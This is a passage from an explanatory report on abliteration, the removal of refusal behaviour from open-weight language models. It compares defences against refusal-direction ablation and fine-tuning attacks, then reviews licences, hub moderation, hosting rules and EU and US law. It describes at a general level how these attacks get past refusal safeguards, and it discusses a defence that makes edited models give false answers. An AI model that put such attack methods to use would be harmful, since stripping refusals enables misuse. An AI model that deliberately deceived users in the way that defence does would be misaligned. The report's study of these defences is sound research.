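Every defence except INSEP left at least two models worse off overall than no defence. Some defences got low harm scores by breaking the model. LAT reduced harm on Llama-3.2 1B almost to zero, but the model then refused 86 percent of the harmless prompts.

ReFAT's result is the most surprising because it did so well in 2024. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered harm under plain ablation only from 0.80 to 0.73 and had no effect under Heretic. Yu and colleagues had tested older models, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume ReFAT's protection will carry over to a new model.

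Brugere and colleagues were also judging their own method. They ran the rival defences with their published default settings, many of them on models those settings weren't chosen for. Searching for better settings raised some scores by up to 0.32. When they counted only the most harmful attack on Qwen2.5 7B, the best tuned rival scored 0.763, still slightly below INSEP's 0.776.

The attacks used largely the same prompt collections as INSEP's training, which probably helped INSEP, although the researchers say the protection also held when the attacker used unrelated prompts. They didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimising directly on the defended model. They say INSEP makes attacks harder but not impossible. The decoy method came out too late for them to include, and they didn't test the extended refusals or DeepRefusal.

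### Attacks the defences were not built for

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences between defences. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama-3.2 1B for 100 steps to make them comply with harmful requests. Harm then ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 across the seven defences, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. INSEP, at 0.72, was indistinguishable from no defence. Under the most harmful abliteration attack on each model, harm had been 0.15 with INSEP and 0.83 without a defence.

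The researchers left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it doesn't help to rank the defences and they consider it a separate problem. Muhamed and colleagues exclude it because, they argue, most people who strip refusals use automated tools that need no training. A defence that blocks only those tools would still stop many casual users, but someone willing to spend a little more on fine-tuning could publish the result for everyone else to download.

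Protection against fine-tuning doesn't guarantee protection against abliteration either. Kuo, Yadav and Smith, who developed ART, also wrote *Open-weight LLM fine-tuning defenses are susceptible to simple attacks* (2026). *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites their work among studies in which attacks that need no gradient training broke two such defences, TAR and SEAM, without destroying the models' abilities. *Fool's Gold* also reports that variants of ablation had an escape rate of 49 to 68 percent in ART's own evaluation.

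None of the tests described here included arbitrary-rank ablation, which does not estimate a refusal direction. Decoys and aliases work by corrupting that estimate, so there is no particular reason to expect them to help against it. DeepRefusal and INSEP change more of the model and might do better, but that is a guess. Resistance to one kind of edit can be a poor predictor of resistance to another, as Young found with Olmo 3.1.

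A developer also has to add any of these defences before the model's first release. Truong points out that aliases are useless if an attacker can get the original weights and edit those instead. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can't get the weights from before decoys were added. These defences therefore can't protect models that people have already downloaded. If the developer also publishes the base model, an attacker could fine-tune it into a chat model that doesn't refuse, though this takes more work than abliteration.

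### False answers in place of refusals

Another approach starts from the assumption that people will succeed in removing refusals. *Fool's Gold* describes a defence that makes an edited model respond to dangerous requests with false content. Unlike the other defences, it is judged by whether the extracted information is true, not by whether the model still refuses. The paper suggests that developers could combine this with decoys, so that a person who got past the decoys would still get unreliable answers.

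If the false content appears only after an edit, it doesn't affect people who use the original model, but it can harm those who edit a model for legitimate reasons. A toxicologist who is refused an answer about a poison at least knows to look elsewhere. The edited model could instead give a fluent wrong answer, and a mistake about which substances are dangerous together could injure someone who asked in order to be safe.

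The deception would also affect research, because automatic judges would probably count a false recipe as full compliance. Studies could then overstate the danger of edited models, and publishers could go on advertising "zero refusals" without knowing that their models had been trained to give false answers. Announcing the defence would warn legitimate users to check the answers, but it would also warn the people it was meant to deceive.

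Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data also leaves an edited model with less to reveal, without deliberately teaching it falsehoods. But a model that lacks a fact may still make up an answer, so people who edit a filtered model also need to check its output.

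## What developers, hubs and governments can do about edited models

No training defence tested so far has withstood fine-tuning, and none can protect weights that people have already downloaded. The remaining measures apply to the people and companies that publish, copy, host or use edited models. Developers can set licence terms, hubs can remove files, hosting companies can check their customers, and governments can impose legal duties. Most of these measures make edited models harder to find or less convenient to use, which deters casual users more than determined ones.

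### Licences

Gemma models released before Gemma 4 are covered by Google's own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026. It lets people edit and share the models, but they must mark changed files as modified and impose Google's use restrictions on anyone who receives a copy. If someone breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and that person must then delete every copy, including edited ones.

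Gemma's restrictions are in a separate policy. One clause, reproduced in AboutCode's database of software licences, forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". It is unclear whether this covers abliteration, because "filter" usually means a separate program that screens text, and refusal is part of the weights. The clause also forbids deliberately making a model break the policy. That would cover someone who writes phishing messages with an edited Gemma, but perhaps not someone who only publishes the edited copy.

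In its Gemma terms, Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it can't remotely restrict a model file on a home computer. The terms are more useful against companies. Google counts offering a model over the internet as distribution, so a company selling access to an edited Gemma 3 would have to follow the terms, and Google could find and sue it.

Enforcement seems to be rare. Roughly a tenth of the uncensored models that 10a Labs traced derive from Gemma, all from versions before Gemma 4, and the firm doesn't describe any case of Google acting against someone who published one.

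Google then dropped its custom terms and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence (noze, *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0*). Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify and redistribute the model for any purpose. Under this licence, Weidmann needed no special permission when he edited Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

European rules also encourage permissive licences. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open-source licence can place almost no limits on use beyond requiring attribution and sharing on comparable terms. A developer whose licence forbade removing refusals would probably lose this exemption. The most powerful models don't qualify for it anyway, so their developers have less to lose by adding such a clause.

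### Model hubs

Hugging Face's content policy gives it several grounds for acting against edited models. The page *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the version captured on 22 August 2026. That version requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code and reserves the right to moderate other content as machine learning develops. It can "unrank" content, which presumably leaves a file online but makes it harder to find.

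Read strictly, the rule about minimising risk could exclude most abliterated models, since the edit makes them more willing to produce such material. Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it that way. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 models on the hub in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". By 11 November the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. If the marketing led to the removal, an uploader could avoid removal by publishing the same weights with a blander description.

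Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, and Stokel-Walker argues that this makes the hub's enforcement of its own policy more pressing. A company of Nvidia's size may worry more about a scandal, but it also sells the chips people use to run open-weight models.

Hugging Face has also been slow to act in much clearer cases. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of image models whose file names made it obvious that they were designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which the hub's policy forbids.

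Hubs could have the most effect by acting against the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies. But one of the three largest accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as uncensored copies, so closing it would remove about 25,000 other models. To spare those, the hub would have to remove the uncensored copies one by one, and the uploader could put them back under another name.

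Developers also get models from places other than Hugging Face. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found mention a separate model registry, and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing an uncensored model from that registry's standard catalogue might therefore affect more developers than deleting the original from Hugging Face.

When a hub removes models, users may upload them elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord, downloaded the models before Civitai removed them, and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The ban therefore ended only Civitai's own distribution of the models.

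Access gates are a milder option. A hub can require people to log in, identify themselves and ask for access before downloading a model. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by NPR, says platforms can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes, but it cautions that people can repurpose features that help medicine or research. The European Commission allows identity checks on open-source models if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But an open-source licence must let everyone who gets the model pass it on, so one verified user can legally publish a copy with no gate.

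### Companies that run edited models

A hosting company has more control than a hub does, because its customers never receive the weights. It can run a classifier on each request and reply to block text that the edited model would no longer refuse to produce. It can also verify customers' identities and keep records of what they do.

The startup Abliteration leaves most of this to its customers and doubts that identity checks are useful. Checks may still deter some people from planning crimes and would give investigators a place to start, though the startup is right that they can't reveal what someone intends. Fame Systems reports strong demand for testing AI agents of the kind that banks and large companies use. Banks and large companies could easily prove who they are, so the checks would mainly burden individuals and small firms.

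The filters on closed models block many safe security requests, so a host that copied them would lose the customers who came to avoid those filters. A classifier that blocked only requests about biological weapons or planning attacks on people would interfere much less with security work.

The same service can attract both attackers and defenders. In October 2026, the startup Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its service in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*). Website owners were hurrying to fix their systems, and some took their sites offline until they had. A model that will write a working exploit could help them test the fix, but it could also help someone attack a site that had not yet installed it.

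Rules for hosts matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A well-funded group could rent the hardware and run an edited copy itself, so the rules would also have to cover companies that rent out computing power. These companies can see that a customer is renting dozens of graphics cards, but may not know which model is running on them. Payment processors could also pressure hosts that charge for access, as they pressured Civitai, though private companies would then be deciding which uses are acceptable.

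### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

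Under the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, someone who develops a model and uploads it to a repository is its provider, and the company hosting the repository is not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Act also ties supply to "commercial activity", which may exclude a hobbyist who publishes an edited model for free.

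In the EU, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes a model poses them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a modification significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

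Abliteration comes nowhere near this threshold. The slowest method in Young's tests took a median of 81 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Such a card does very roughly $10^{15}$ calculations a second, so the search used about

$$81 \times 60 \times 10^{15} \approx 5 \times 10^{18}$$

calculations. If the person making the edit can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission uses a third of a fixed figure instead. That gives about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for an ordinary general-purpose model and $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for one with systemic risk. The edit falls short of the lower figure by a factor of nearly 7,000 and of the higher one by a factor of nearly 700,000.

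The European Commission chose computing as a measure because modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and more training usually means a bigger change. But abliteration can change how a model responds to dangerous requests with hardly any computing. A regulator could argue that abliterating a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing the edit uses. The guidelines allow this argument because they treat the one-third rule as indicative and require case-by-case assessment. In its FAQ, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold.

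Even if the person who made an edit did count as a provider, their duties would be light in most cases. They would have to document the edit, describe any new training data and have a copyright policy, but only for the modification itself. These duties would not include restoring refusals, and many publishers of open-source models would be exempt from the documentation.

The stricter duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with systemic risk. Many edited models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and models of that size normally take far less training compute than the systemic-risk threshold.

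A company that sells access to an edited model in the EU may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, which is a product built around a model. It can also become the provider of the model itself if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market.

The original developer carries most of the responsibility. The European Commission gives heavy modifiers of systemic-risk models their own duties partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. Abliteration is easy to foresee, so by that reasoning developers should assess such models on the assumption that someone will remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

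The Commission says it may change its approach. It could instead assess a modification by its effect, for example by comparing how often the model refuses dangerous requests before and after. That would cover abliteration, but it could also impose duties on people who only want to reduce over-refusal, and the result would depend on which test prompts and judge were used.

### The position in the United States

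American measures focus on companies that develop the most advanced models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework by 1 August for reviewing models before release. It also called for a classified test of the models' cyber capabilities. In September, technology companies signed an accord at the White House, which is also voluntary. Members of Congress have seen demonstrations of edited models.

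State laws on frontier developers have a similar focus. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, so it does not cover someone who abliterates a model on a laptop. Ordinary criminal law still applies to people who use an edited model to commit fraud or make threats, but authorities generally act only after someone has noticed the conduct.

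### Whether to restrict access

Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, arguing for restriction because nearly the best capability is available "to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so it benefits from such warnings. Still, restrictions don't have to stop everyone to be useful, since small obstacles may be enough to put off people who are curious, impulsive or unskilled.

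10a Labs found that uploads grew after Heretic's release, and that the number of applications grew once a registry made models easy to install. This gives some support to the idea that making the models less convenient would reduce their use, at least among casual users. Nobody has tested this by removing the models and measuring what happens.

Determined users would be much harder to stop. They could recreate a deleted model with Heretic, which Weidmann wants to keep available whatever the hubs decide. The edit takes so few resources that a hub would have to remove the original models as well to prevent it. Hosting rules could slow a group that wanted a very large edited model, but they wouldn't affect a person editing a small one.

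Restrictions would also hinder research. Audits like Young's need the strongest published edits for comparison, and Fafuła and Ko studied copies that other people had made. Hubs could limit access to approved researchers, but someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and people working independently would have the most trouble qualifying.

Weidmann objects more broadly that restrictions leave unrestricted models in the hands of the powerful. Governments and large companies can edit models themselves or get vetted access, so banning hubs from hosting edited models would hardly affect them. But hobbyists can also make the edits themselves, which weakens his claim that such a ban would entrench existing power. His objection is stronger for models too large to run at home, because ordinary users can reach those only through a host. It would be stronger still if developers stopped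 publishing weights, since users would then have nothing to edit.
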